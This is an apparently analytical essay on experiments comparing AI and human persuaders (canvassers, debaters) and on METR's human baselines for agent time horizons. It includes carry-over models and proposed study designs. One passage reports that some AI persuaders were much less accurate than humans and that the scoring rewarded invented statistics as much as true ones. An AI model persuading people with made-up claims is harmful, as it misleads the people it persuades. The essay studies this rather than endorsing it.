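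Coaching raised the debaters from about 3 checkable claims per conversation to about 4.6, judging by the increase the researchers report. The handicapped AI made about 12, in messages of similar length, but only tied with them. If only the number of claims mattered, the handicapped AI should have won comfortably, because the step from 4.6 claims to 12 is proportionally nearly as big as the step from 12 to 37, which came with a gain of 4.2 points. The debaters probably had some other strength that made up for making fewer claims. The researchers' model offers some weak support for this, because with every condition included it puts humans 1.4 points ahead of an AI that makes the same number of claims, although the interval just includes zero.

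Another possible explanation is that people argue less with a machine. In experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed questions such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. Some believed they were chatting with a person and others with an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. Many people in the pilot studies thought an AI's position was fixed, so they may have seen little point in trying to change it.

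Persuadees rated the slower, briefer AI 7.5 points more human-like than the unrestricted one, so they may have argued with it more, which could explain part of the handicap's effect. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may also leave people little time to think of objections. An experiment could separate these explanations by telling a random half of the persuadees that they are talking to an AI and independently varying the length of its messages.

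Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and persuadees were nearly as likely to suspect an honest partner of making things up as a dishonest one. Some AI models were more accurate than the humans, and others were much less accurate. This design gives an AI the same score whether it wins by quoting correct statistics or inventing them, which matters if the score is meant to represent professional competence.

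### Asking for real money

The fourth experiment asked participants to donate to Save the Children, because people can move a slider on a survey without giving anything up. AppcoUK had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 AppcoUK canvassers for a median of ten minutes, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give away. A control group had a neutral chat before making the same choice.

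Earlier work had found that giving people a lot of general information does little to make them act, so this time the researchers instructed Claude to explain what a donation achieves in practice.

Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. Claude's advantage was 14.7 pence, or 14.7% of the bonus, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1. Claude persuaded 6 percentage points more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more.

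Persuadees then rated their partner on seven techniques that might encourage giving, such as helping them plan to donate or starting with a small commitment and building up. Claude was rated higher on all seven, although its instructions covered only one. The most likely reason is that people who have just been persuaded rate everything about the conversation more highly, so these ratings are weak evidence of how Claude persuaded them.

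The experiment addresses the complaint that canvassers in the attitude experiments had to argue about policies they did not normally work on. Here they were raising money for a cause their firm knew well, and the AI still easily outperformed them. But Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that results involving fractions of a pound may not generalize to real decisions about giving, and Hackenburg and colleagues themselves call the donation low-stakes. AppcoUK's real donors gave an average of about £36.50 each, and because this was their own money rather than a bonus from a survey company, they had a much better reason to argue back.

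### What remained months later

In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back, and 2,782 persuadees from the attitude experiments rated the same proposals again, a median of ten months after their conversations.

| | Straight after the chat (pp) | At follow-up (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| AI effect | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human effect | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |
| AI advantage | 5.6 | 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4) |

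The AI kept only about 14% of its persuasive effect, while the humans' effect was too small to distinguish from zero. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Together, the two studies suggest that the effect keeps declining well beyond the first few weeks.

There is no clear evidence that the donation effect lasted. About four and a half months after their conversations, persuadees received another £1 and could again give some of it to Save the Children. Those who had talked to Claude gave 1.4 pence more than those who had talked to a canvasser, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0 pence.

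The follow-up was not preregistered, and only some of the persuadees returned. Those who had talked to an AI were about as likely to return as those who had talked to a human, and the AI's larger effect on attitudes remained after several corrections for those who did not return.

The lasting effects, though small, help address an old worry about this kind of experiment, which is that persuadees might tell researchers what they seem to want to hear. An AI that argues at great length makes it very obvious what that is. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that such politeness would be unlikely to last for months. That is a fair reply for the 1.9 points that survived, but it doesn't show that all of the original 12.9 points were real changes of mind that later faded.

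The size of the AI advantage depends heavily on when researchers measure it. An agent that repairs a program has usually finished the job, and the program will still work in ten months unless something else changes. If a persuasion task must also produce a lasting result, the relevant advantage is 1.5 points rather than 5.6.

### Typing, trust and attention

Several objections to these experiments arise because the humans had to type. Canvassers normally talk to people, and they had no practice chats before the first conversation. Each held about 50 conversations in each experiment, which gave them time to adjust, but they could never use their voice or face. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that other large experiments have found only a small benefit from video over text in political messages, and no benefit from adding skilled, nonjudgmental listening to video conversations.

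Those findings weaken the idea that a human face would make up for the canvassers' disadvantage, but they don't cover speed. The debaters wrote about 34 words a minute, and people talk several times faster than that. The AI would need a couple of minutes to speak 294 words. A spoken contest would therefore narrow the difference in output by speeding up the humans and slowing down the AI. The tie between the coached debaters and the slower AI suggests that this could matter a lot, but it would take an experiment to find out.

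The ban on pasting text raises a similar problem. It stopped human persuaders from secretly using a chatbot, which would have ruined the comparison, but it also stopped them from using prepared answers. Nor could they type while the persuadee was typing. The researchers concede that these rules may have slowed the humans down. A professional who raises money by text message would normally have a file of good answers ready, so a fairer version of the study could let persuaders write their own notes under supervision and paste from those.

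A second group of objections concerns the audience. The persuadees were paid survey takers, many of whom took part more than once. The AI still had a lead in their first sessions, so its lead probably did not depend on participants learning how the game worked. But everyone had agreed to have the conversation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them afterwards. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% of whom replied.

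That response rate is evidence about reach. It would count against the AI's advantage only if human volunteers texting the same voters had received more replies, and Tadepalli gives no such figure. The argument about attention is relevant to the comparison with professionals, though. Much of a canvasser's skill may lie in getting a stranger to stop and listen before closing the door. The experiments supplied a willing listener every time, so they tested only how well the professionals persuaded people who were already listening.

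Linch places current AI persuasion somewhere between the median human and the median professional. This is compatible with the experiments because Linch is rating a much broader set of abilities, including mass persuasion, building relationships and shaping what people pay attention to. An AI could beat canvassers in a 14-minute chat and still be worse than a professional at most of these abilities. Linch also admits to relying more on a general impression of AI's effects in the world, which has no control group, than on the limited experimental evidence.

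The objection about trust is harder to answer, because all the persuaders were strangers to their audience. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the AI's lead may not extend to a persuader whom the audience already knows, and many people who persuade for a living depend on being known. The experiments also included no salespeople, negotiators or trial lawyers, who often deal with people who have opposing interests and a reason to be suspicious. Debaters are experts in argument, but they usually try to impress judges, who have no position of their own to give up.

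### Which conditions match those of agent tests

The comparison with experienced canvassers comes close to matching the expertise of the paid professionals METR uses. The match is incomplete because METR's programmers work at a computer as usual, while the canvassers, who normally talk to people, had to write. If writing made them a point or two less persuasive, the AI's advantage over professionals at their best would be about 4 or 5 points rather than 5.9.

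The conversations were much shorter than METR's longer tasks. The data don't show what would happen if a canvasser had three hours with someone, or if the AI had already used its 37 best facts.

The stakes were high only for the human persuaders. Nobody bore the consequences of a bad decision, and persuaders earned as much for winning with a false claim as with a true one.

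## Persuasion campaigns that run over several sessions

A canvasser who loses to an AI in a 14-minute chat might still beat it over a three-month campaign. A campaign is a series of sessions with the same persuadee, each building on the earlier ones, which gives a professional time to earn trust and learn what the persuadee really objects to. Hackenburg and colleagues could not test this because, although persuadees could return for more sessions, each session within an experiment was about a different policy. They leave it to future work to test whether repeated conversations have a cumulative effect.

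No published study appears to have compared a current AI with professional persuaders over several sessions. There is separate evidence on how long the effects of canvassing last, how people react to weeks of conversation with the same AI, and how an older AI performed compared with professional debt collectors.

### What humans would need to catch up

A simple carry-over model gives a rough idea of what it would take. Suppose each session adds e points to the persuadee's rating, and a fraction r of the accumulated effect survives until the next session. The effect right after session n is then

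Eₙ = e + r Eₙ₋₁ = e (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

As the campaign goes on, rⁿ shrinks toward zero and the total approaches e / (1 − r). If an AI adds 12.9 points per session, as in the conversations with a later follow-up, and half the total persists between sessions, the total would level off at 25.8 points. For humans, who added 7.3 points, it would level off at 14.6 with the same r. Humans would match the AI's total if 7.3 / (1 − r) = 25.8, which requires an r of about 0.72.

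| Sessions | AI, r = 0.5 | Humans, r = 0.5 | Humans, r = 0.72 | Humans, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 19.4 | 11.0 | 12.6 | 13.1 |
| 3 | 22.6 | 12.8 | 16.3 | 17.8 |
| 6 | 25.4 | 14.4 | 22.4 | 26.9 |
| 12 | 25.8 | 14.6 | 25.6 | 34.0 |

With an r of 0.72, humans are still 3 points behind after six sessions and need about a dozen to catch up. With an r of 0.8, they take the lead in the sixth session. If both sides retain the same fraction, the AI advantage doubles from 5.6 points to 11.2, so a longer campaign does not necessarily favor the professional.

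The AI's r of 0.5 is only an illustration, and the real value depends on how far apart the sessions are. Whatever the value, to tie with the AI, humans must lose only 57% as large a fraction of their effect between sessions as the AI does (7.3 / 12.9). If the AI keeps 80%, humans need to keep about 89%. In the ten-month follow-up, the AI instead kept more of its effect than humans did, an estimated 14% compared with 5%. The human estimate is very imprecise, and anything from nothing to about a quarter would fit the data.

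### Where the model could go wrong

The model assumes that effects add together, that every session adds the same amount, that the same fraction of the effect remains after every gap between sessions, and that the rating scale has no ceiling.

The scale's ceiling is a problem. If about half of people barely move, as Moore and colleagues found within single conversations, an average effect of 25.8 points means the rest move about 52 points. But someone who starts at 50 on a 100-point scale has only 50 points left. The AI would reach this ceiling before human persuaders did, so the humans would seem to catch up even if their effects faded as fast as the AI's.

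A constant r also fits poorly with the evidence on fading. In earlier work, around 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, and in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, 14% of the AI's effect remained after ten months. If the effect shrank by 60% every month, almost nothing would be left by then. The two figures fit better if the effect shrinks by 60% in the first month and by about 10% a month after that, which leaves 15% after ten months. With that pattern, six monthly sessions that each add 12.9 points would build up to 34 points, compared with 21 in the simple model with r = 0.4.

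This rough calculation draws on two studies that used different AI models, but it suggests that the outcome of a long campaign depends mainly on the part of the effect that fades slowly. The ten-month effects may therefore be a better guide to a long campaign than the immediate ones.

Trust could make later sessions more effective than earlier ones. If each session with professionals added one point more than the last, their sixth would add 12.3 points, nearly as much as the AI's first. Fatigue would make later sessions less effective, and it could hurt an AI that wins by supplying many facts, because the AI may use up the best ones early. If each AI session added half as much as the one before, still with r = 0.5, the AI's total would be 12.9 points after each of the first two sessions and 9.7 after the third. Professionals who added 7.3 points every session, with the same r, would overtake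 the AI in the third session, with a total of 12.8.

### How long the effects of canvassing last

Doorstep canvassing provides good evidence that human persuasion can last. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three field experiments in which 230 canvassers talked to 6,869 voters in seven parts of the United States. In the first, canvassers tried to increase support for policies that help unauthorized immigrants. They asked for the voter's opinion, listened without judging, exchanged personal stories and then made their arguments. This took 11 minutes on average. A second group of voters had a five-minute version without the stories, and a placebo group had a one-minute chat about an unrelated subject such as housing.

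Many people never answer the door, and those who do may differ from those who don't. The placebo chat let Kalla and Broockman compare only people who had answered, because canvassers in all three groups knocked and confirmed the voter's name before the scripts diverged.

The full conversation moved an index of policy views by 0.11 standard deviations after a week, 0.06 after a month and 0.08 after three to six months. The rise from 0.06 to 0.08 is well within sampling error. The version without stories had no detectable effect. The first and last figures suggest that 73% of the one-week effect remained about four and a half months later, but that ratio is very uncertain. It also excludes any fading before the earliest survey, which began four days after the visit.

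An earlier experiment, *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016), similarly found that a ten-minute doorstep conversation in South Florida reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Six weeks after the visits, the researchers showed voters an advertisement attacking a law that protects transgender people from discrimination. Support for the law fell among both canvassed and uncanvassed voters, then recovered by the three-month survey, and canvassed voters remained more supportive throughout. Real campaigns have opponents, so it would be worth including opposing messages in any contest between human and AI persuaders.

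These effects seem to have lasted much better than those of the human persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' text chats, but the issues and the way of talking were different. Stories and careful listening gave the human persuaders no advantage over facts right after the chats, but may still have longer-lasting effects.

Speaking face to face may not be essential. In Kalla and Broockman's third experiment, canvassers exchanged stories by phone, and the average effect was 0.04 standard deviations, half the effect of the doorstep visits in the second experiment. But among people who got into the conversation, the estimates were 0.08 by phone and 0.10 in person. Most of the difference between the average effects came from people who identified themselves but didn't go on to talk.

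None of this shows what experienced professionals can do over a campaign. The canvassers in the immigration experiment were staff and volunteers of community groups who had never held this kind of conversation before, and they spoke with each voter only once. The experiments are evidence about r, but they don't measure what a second visit would add.

### Weeks of conversation with the same AI

Several research groups have asked people to talk to an AI repeatedly, but mostly to study something other than persuasion toward a fixed position. The closest in subject is *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), a dataset collected from 770 Italian adults. Each participant had four weekly conversations about climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation with one of four AI models, such as GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, keeping the same topic and model throughout. After each ten-turn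 session, participants rated how much their opinion had changed and how strongly they held to their original arguments. They also divided an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity.

Researchers can use these ratings to see whether people report more or less change from week to week, but not to estimate e or r. The design has no control conversations and no human persuaders. Participants judged their own change of opinion instead of rating the same claim before and after, so someone who reports a change in week three could mean the change from that week's session or from all three. The AI also had no position to argue for. It was instructed to point out fallacies, keep its replies to about 100 words and not let the user change the subject.

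Two randomized trials give better evidence on whether trust or fatigue predominates. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people talked to it once and answered a final survey a month later. The researchers adjusted the AI's internal activity to make it act either warmer and more eager for a relationship or colder and more formal.

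In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and got used to the cold ones. They rated the two about equally helpful throughout the month. This hints that charm wears off faster than usefulness, which would favor an AI that persuades with information. But such an AI has to keep finding new things to say about the same issue, whereas a useful adviser can help with a new problem every day.

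Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Some discussed personal problems every other day with an AI that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, while a control group had no AI conversations. People who talked to the agreeable or neutral AI felt slightly more understood as the weeks passed, even though the AI had no memory of earlier sessions. Their mood and certainty about their own views stayed the same or fell slightly.

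In Kirk and colleagues' trial, by contrast, the sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week. The trials used different AI systems, schedules and questions, and any of these could explain the disagreement. Kirk and colleagues also found that people became sadder about ending the conversations even as they felt less understood, so attachment and trust do not necessarily rise together. A persuader has to disagree with people, which makes it most like Ibrahim and colleagues' challenging AI, and neither trial establishes whether trust in a persuader would rise or fall over repeated sessions.

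*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a review of this kind of research, describes other trials lasting three to twelve weeks, with outcomes such as loneliness, intimacy and socializing. It warns that participants who know researchers are recording them may behave differently from ordinary users, and that scheduled sessions over many weeks cause people to drop out.

### Two contests between humans and AI

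*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports a blinded seven-day comparison in which 22 participants each talked to both an AI and a human operator. Participants trusted the AI more (p = 0.007), and 46% complied with the AI's request, compared with 18% for the human's.

This is a big difference, but if everyone received both requests, it amounts to about ten people against four. Participants also talked to both partners during the same week, so experience with one could have changed how they treated the other. The study suggests that an AI's lead can last through several days of contact, but it is too small to estimate how the lead changes from day to day, and a week is short compared with most professional campaigns.

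Human debt collectors outperformed an older AI in a much larger study. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) analyzed calls to borrowers whose overdue debts to a Chinese online lender entered collection in 2021 and 2022. The AI followed a script and spoke in a voice that people easily recognized as synthetic, so how far it trailed the human collectors is weak evidence about current systems. The study is still useful because it follows repeated contact for a year.

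The lender left nearly all debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) with the AI permanently, while humans took over larger ones within six days. Choi and colleagues compared debts just below and just above that limit. The share of the overdue amount collected was lower for the debts left with the AI, by 4 percentage points on the second day, 9 points after a month and 5 points after a year.

The AI's partial recovery shows how a ceiling can look like catching up, since borrowers can repay a debt only once. After the first month, the human collectors had little left to collect and called less often. The AI kept calling almost twice a day and gradually collected money from its borrowers that the humans had already collected from theirs.

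The lender also ran a randomized experiment with larger debts. Humans handled half of them from the start, and the AI handled the other half for four days before humans took over. The AI group was 12 points behind by day 5, 2 points behind by day 10 and 0.8 points behind by day 30. That last gap barely shrank over the next 11 months, but the harm from a poor first call by a human, such as an inexperienced collector, mostly disappeared within days. Borrowers who had started with the AI were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 payments.

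In the carry-over model, a bad first session only lowers the starting total, and later sessions soon make up the difference. The debt results suggest that it can also damage later sessions. The same might happen to a human who bores the persuadee, or to a current AI if the persuadee discovers in week three that they have been corresponding with a machine.

During the early stage, a different human usually took over an unpaid debt each day, so the lender's system was not a campaign in the strict sense. Humans also called two to four times as often as the AI during the first 25 days of the comparison around the 300-yuan limit. A fair test has to keep the same human on each debt and have humans and the AI call equally often.

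### Building a campaign experiment

The researchers should randomly assign each persuadee to one professional canvasser or one version of an AI model for the whole campaign. If persuadees switched between a human and an AI, the first persuader's effect would carry over into the second's results. The researchers also have to keep the same version of the model available until the last session, which may be months after a newer one has replaced it.

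They should assign the number of sessions at random too, so that the longest campaigns don't simply contain the most stubborn people, or the most interested ones. A design with six weekly slots of 15 minutes could use these groups, with the first three in both an AI and a human version:

| Group | What happens | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Full campaign | Six persuasive sessions | How effects build up |
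| Early session only | One persuasive session, then five neutral chats with the same persuader | How fast one session's effect fades |
| One long session | 90 minutes of persuasion in the first week | Whether spacing out the same active time helps |
| Control series | Six neutral chats | How ratings drift without persuasion |

The neutral chats in the second group keep the relationship going without adding arguments. If the effect of the first session fades more slowly in this group with human persuaders than with AI, humans have the higher r. The control series needs as many sessions and surveys as the full campaign, since people who answer the same question a dozen times may settle on an answer or get tired of thinking about it.

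Professionals normally keep notes on the people they deal with, and a canvasser with 30 persuadees could hardly manage without them. The simplest fair arrangement is to give both the canvasser and the AI the full transcripts of earlier sessions, plus a page of notes that each writes after every session. The time the canvasser spends reading this material and writing notes should count as active time. Memory may matter less than it seems to, since Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some of their AI systems access to previous chats, and this did not affect how engaging, likeable or helpful people found them. But a persuader without memory could repeat an argument that the persuadee refuted last week, so it would be worth adding an AI group without memory to measure how much the sessions build on one another.

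Persuadees should rate the policy before and after every session. Suppose the control group's average rating stays at 50, while the campaign group's is 62 after the first session, 56 just before the second and 65 after it. The first session added 12 points and half of that gain remained when the second began, so r is 0.5. The second session added only 9 points, so the assumption that each session adds the same amount does not hold in this example.

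As in a test of a single conversation, a random half of the persuadees should skip the intermediate ratings and rate the policy only at the start, at the end and in the later follow-ups, which might come one, four and ten months after the last session. The canvassing researchers presented their surveys as general opinion polls unconnected with the visits and included many unrelated questions. Doing the same would help here, because a persuadee who has spent six weeks with a likeable canvasser has more reason to give a polite answer than one who spent 14 minutes.

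### People who drop out

Campaigns can lose far more participants than single conversations. Fewer than one in three of the 2,644 people who registered for Carrillo and colleagues' study finished all four sessions, although 89% completed Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, only 3.5% to 5% of matched persuadees left before giving the main final answer.

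People who stop attending sessions may still answer the final survey, so researchers should keep surveying them and count them in the group to which they were assigned. Keeping people interested is part of a persuader's job, and the results should reflect how well each persuader does it.

Some people will refuse the survey too. If more people leave one group than the other, the remaining groups are no longer comparable. Lee bounds, which Hackenburg and colleagues used for their much smaller losses, give a worst and a best case for the AI advantage. Suppose 100 people start each type of campaign, and 90 in the AI group but only 75 in the human group answer the final survey. The AI group then includes about 15 people who would not have answered if they had been talking to a human. Because the researchers can't tell which 15, they remove the 15 highest ratings from the AI group and calculate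 the AI advantage, then put them back, remove the 15 lowest and calculate it again.

If ratings average 60 among the 90 people in the AI group and 52 in the human group, the AI advantage appears to be 8 points. If the top 15 in the AI group average 90, removing them lowers that group's average to 54 and the advantage to 2 points. If the bottom 15 average 20, removing them raises the average to 68 and the advantage to 16 points. Apart from sampling error, the true advantage among people who would have answered after either campaign lies between 2 and 16 points.

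This reasoning assumes that the type of persuader affects dropout in only one direction. If some participants would leave because the persuader is human and others because it is an AI, the bounds may be wrong. The bounds also become narrow whenever both groups lose the same share of participants, even if that share is two-thirds. The comparison may then be accurate for those who stayed, but they could be unusually patient or fond of arguing.

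### Signs that professionals are catching up

If half of the persuasive effect carries over from each session to the next for both AI and professionals, the carry-over model predicts that the AI advantage grows from 5.6 points after one session to 11 after six. An advantage that stays at 5.6 would therefore suggest that the professionals' effects last longer, that professionals improve with each session or that the AI is running out of things to say. A study can show that professionals are catching up only if the advantage shrinks as the assigned number of sessions increases, by more than sampling error could explain.

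If the AI's advantage over human professionals shrinks across sessions, ratings taken before and after each session would help to show why. If the professionals lose less of their gains between sessions than the AI does, their persuasion lasts longer. If they gain more in later sessions than in the first, trust or knowledge of the persuadee is probably helping. The advantage could also shrink because the AI's gains collapse while the professionals' gains stay the same. The professionals would still be catching up in that case, but a better supply of arguments might restore the AI's lead.

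Researchers then need to rule out a ceiling effect. They can do this by choosing firm opponents before the campaign begins, since these people have the most room to move, and checking whether the advantage shrinks among them as well. This is safer than looking separately at persuadees who are still below 50 after several sessions with either type of persuader, because the two types would have left different people in that group. The Lee bounds for the change in the advantage should also stay below zero.

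The follow-ups matter most if the aim is a lasting change of mind. Suppose professionals trail the AI by 6 points after one session and by 1 point after six, but the gap between the six-session groups is back to 5 points four months later. The professionals would have nearly caught up only while they kept visiting. If the AI's lead had instead disappeared or reversed at four months, a single-session test would have led to the wrong conclusion about long persuasion tasks.

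## Novices and professionals as the comparison for agent tasks

The experiments with crowd workers, debaters and canvassers show how much AI's advantage in persuasion depends on the opponent. To do the same for agent tasks, researchers would need a more reliable estimate of professionals' success rate, and an estimate of novices' success rate on the same tasks.

### METR's professionals

Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours. Most participants had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they had about five years of relevant experience on average. On most tasks they worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents, and METR recorded their screens to deter cheating.

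On tasks of under a minute, people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts (95%). The rate is high partly because Kwa and colleagues dropped five draft tasks after more than one person failed them. METR's own staff did these short tasks, while outside contractors did the longer ones.

The 51% success rate on longer tasks is less certain. It comes from 286 successes in 558 attempts across two collections of tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench. But an appendix lists the same 286 successes in about 460 attempts for HCAST alone, a rate of 62%. RE-Bench may explain the difference. People doing its tasks had eight hours to score as highly as they could, with no target to reach, so their attempts may have counted towards the total but not as successes.

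METR's pay scheme probably lowered the contractors' success rate too. They earned bonuses for finishing a task and for finishing it faster than others, so someone stuck on a hard task could often earn more by guessing or by giving up and starting another. Some failures also seemed to come from boredom, interruptions or a lack of the right expertise. Kwa and colleagues fitted the success curve to the human results and got a time horizon of about 1.5 hours, even though METR was willing to pay for up to eight hours per task. They consider the 1.5-hour figure artificially low.

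METR times only the successful attempts, partly because of these problems and partly because of cost. Measuring how the chance of success grows with time would take many more attempts per task. But leaving out failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, especially the longest tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed.

### What happens when failures count

Suppose four programmers try to repair a program. One succeeds after 40 minutes and another after 90, while the other two are still stuck when they stop at two hours. The geometric mean of the successful times is 60 minutes, but it took 90 minutes for half the group to finish. If the failures are counted, an AI that can do the task gets credit for a 90-minute task instead of a 60-minute one. If the two unsuccessful programmers had left after five minutes for better-paid work, their failures would carry almost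 no information about the task's length.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid METR's analysis to include failed human attempts and the uncertainty in each task's human time. Including the failures raised AI time horizons by 28% to 47%. A five-hour horizon would become about 6.4 to 7.4 hours, even though the AI completed the same tasks.

The choice of people could matter more than the convention for calculating human times, which METR (2026) estimated could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. Baseliners differ in speed, and an error as large as those differences in all the human times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 12 hours could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. METR's error isn't necessarily that large, but the calculation shows roughly how much using consistently faster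 or slower people could affect the results.

These choices affect the growth of time horizons much less, because an error that affects every task equally also affects old and new AI systems equally. In ErnestScribbler's variations, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. An error that grows with task length may be an exception. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best baseliners, those tasks would look too short, and the newest AI systems would look less capable than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

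Some long tasks have no human timings. Of the 169 tasks for which Kwa and colleagues reported the source of the human time, 21 had only a researcher's estimate. METR later expanded its collection to about 230 tasks (METR, 2026). Cotra warns in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that estimates are more common for the long tasks, which now matter most. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

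In a comparison with persuasion, even failures from lost interest have to count, because a canvasser who loses interest halfway through a chat still contributes to the average human effect. Researchers can reduce careless failures by paying people by the hour with a bonus for success, but they shouldn't remove the remaining failures from only one domain.

### Should humans set the pass mark?

Some critics of METR's method argue that a 50% success rate is the wrong standard for human-level performance, because professionals don't reach it on the longest tasks either. They propose measuring the longest task on which an AI is at least as reliable as METR's baseliners. By that measure, GPT-5 outperformed the baseliners on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours, although its 50% time horizon was about 2.3 hours.

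The calculation finds where the human and AI success curves cross. With the same symbols as before, and subscripts A for the AI and H for humans, the crossing point t* satisfies

log₂ t* = (b_A log₂ h_A − b_H log₂ h_H) / (b_A − b_H)

The result is unstable when the two slopes are close, because the denominator is then near zero. Suppose the AI has a two-hour horizon, and the humans have a 1.5-hour horizon and a slope of 0.4.

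| AI's slope | AI's 50% horizon | Where humans catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 0.45 | 2 hours | 20 hours |
| 0.41 | 2 hours | About 23 years |

With real data, this method gave Claude Opus 4.5 a human-relative horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, compared with METR's 50% horizon of about 4 hours and 49 minutes. When the critics assumed that better-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, that horizon fell to 35.9 minutes. They presented the larger figure as a sign that METR needs better human baselines, not as a realistic estimate of what the AI could do.

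The critics are right that the human success rate matters, and a fixed 50% threshold can make an AI look weak on tasks that most people fail. But the task length at which AI and human success rates cross is a poor replacement, because it is often far longer than any task anyone has attempted. It is much safer to subtract the human success rate from the AI success rate at lengths that both groups have tried.

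### Week-long tasks and judgment

By November 2026, AI systems had moved well beyond the range where METR had good human data. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

A week-long horizon is strong evidence that AI agents can now do substantial technical work, but weaker evidence about how they compare with professionals, because the human times for the longer tasks in the update by Kinniment and colleagues are estimates. To calculate the AI advantage, METR would have to pay a group of professionals to spend a week on each task and record how many fail.

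The same update included tasks without quick, automatic feedback. METR asked AI systems to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. It also asked them to design new tests of AI ability, which its researchers then judged. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of these tests useful, but also rated the work of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, AI designs had been clearly below it.

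OpenAI has similarly found that its models do less well on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. One possible reason is that developers can train an AI on millions of programming problems because a computer can check the answers, but nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice.

The result also depends on whom AI is compared with. METR's staff design tests of AI for a living, and a novice attempting the same work would probably produce nothing METR could use. On such a task, AI could do much worse than specialists and still match or beat novices. Difficulty in checking the work can't fully explain where AI falls behind, because persuasion also involves judgment and has no automatic check on whether an argument is working, yet AI beats professionals at it in short chats.

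### A test with novices

Nobody appears to have given crowd workers the kind of 5-to-30-minute agent tasks that METR gives to professionals. Such a test would be the closest match to a persuasion experiment in which AI competes with ordinary people for 14 minutes. Task length should still be based on how long professionals take, because many novices would never finish.

METR already has tasks in this range. Their exact lengths matter little for the AI, since Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but they could matter a lot for novices. A five-minute task may need one command that anyone can look up, while a half-hour task may need several ideas that take months to learn.

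Researchers should choose the tasks before seeing how AI does on them. Kwa and colleagues point out that the creators of many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, deliberately pick problems that current AI does badly on, which makes people look better by comparison. A test made only of problems that AI solves easily would bias the comparison in AI's favor.

#### Screening

The novices should come from the same pool as the lay persuaders, and ideally the same people would do both tests in random order. A screening survey can ask about courses and jobs in a dozen fields, so applicants can't guess which answer will get them into the study. A short quiz would then catch trained programmers who hid their experience.

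Persuasion studies need the same screening. The random laypeople in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments may have included a few salespeople. But a few experts could skew an agent test more. If 3% of a sample are programmers who pass 90% of the tasks and everyone else passes none, the average pass rate is 2.7%, all of it from the programmers.

Researchers should not, however, remove novices who read slowly or are bad with computers unless they also remove such people from the persuasion test. They have to stop participants from secretly using a chatbot, too. METR discarded attempts by baseliners who used forbidden AI tools, and crowd workers facing a programming task would be even more tempted to use them.

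#### Instructions

Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, professionals spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. On an eight-minute task, that leaves two to six minutes for the work itself.

Novices and professionals should both first complete an untimed practice task that shows them how to open files and submit an answer. Timing would start when they first see the real task, because reading and understanding a problem is part of solving it.

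Deciding how much to explain is harder. An instruction to "restart the server from the command line" is clear to a programmer but meaningless to many other people. Researchers could give a random half of the novices the instructions written for professionals and the other half a version with every technical term explained. If the explanations raise the pass rate from 3% to 20%, vocabulary was a large part of the problem. If the rate stays near 3%, the novices lacked the skill itself.

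#### Time limits and people who never finish

A strict time limit could hide what novices can do slowly, so they might get three times as long as professionals typically need. The researchers should record the time of every success and report pass rates at several limits. A novice who repairs a program in 80 minutes would fail a 30-minute test but has shown more ability than someone who could never repair it.

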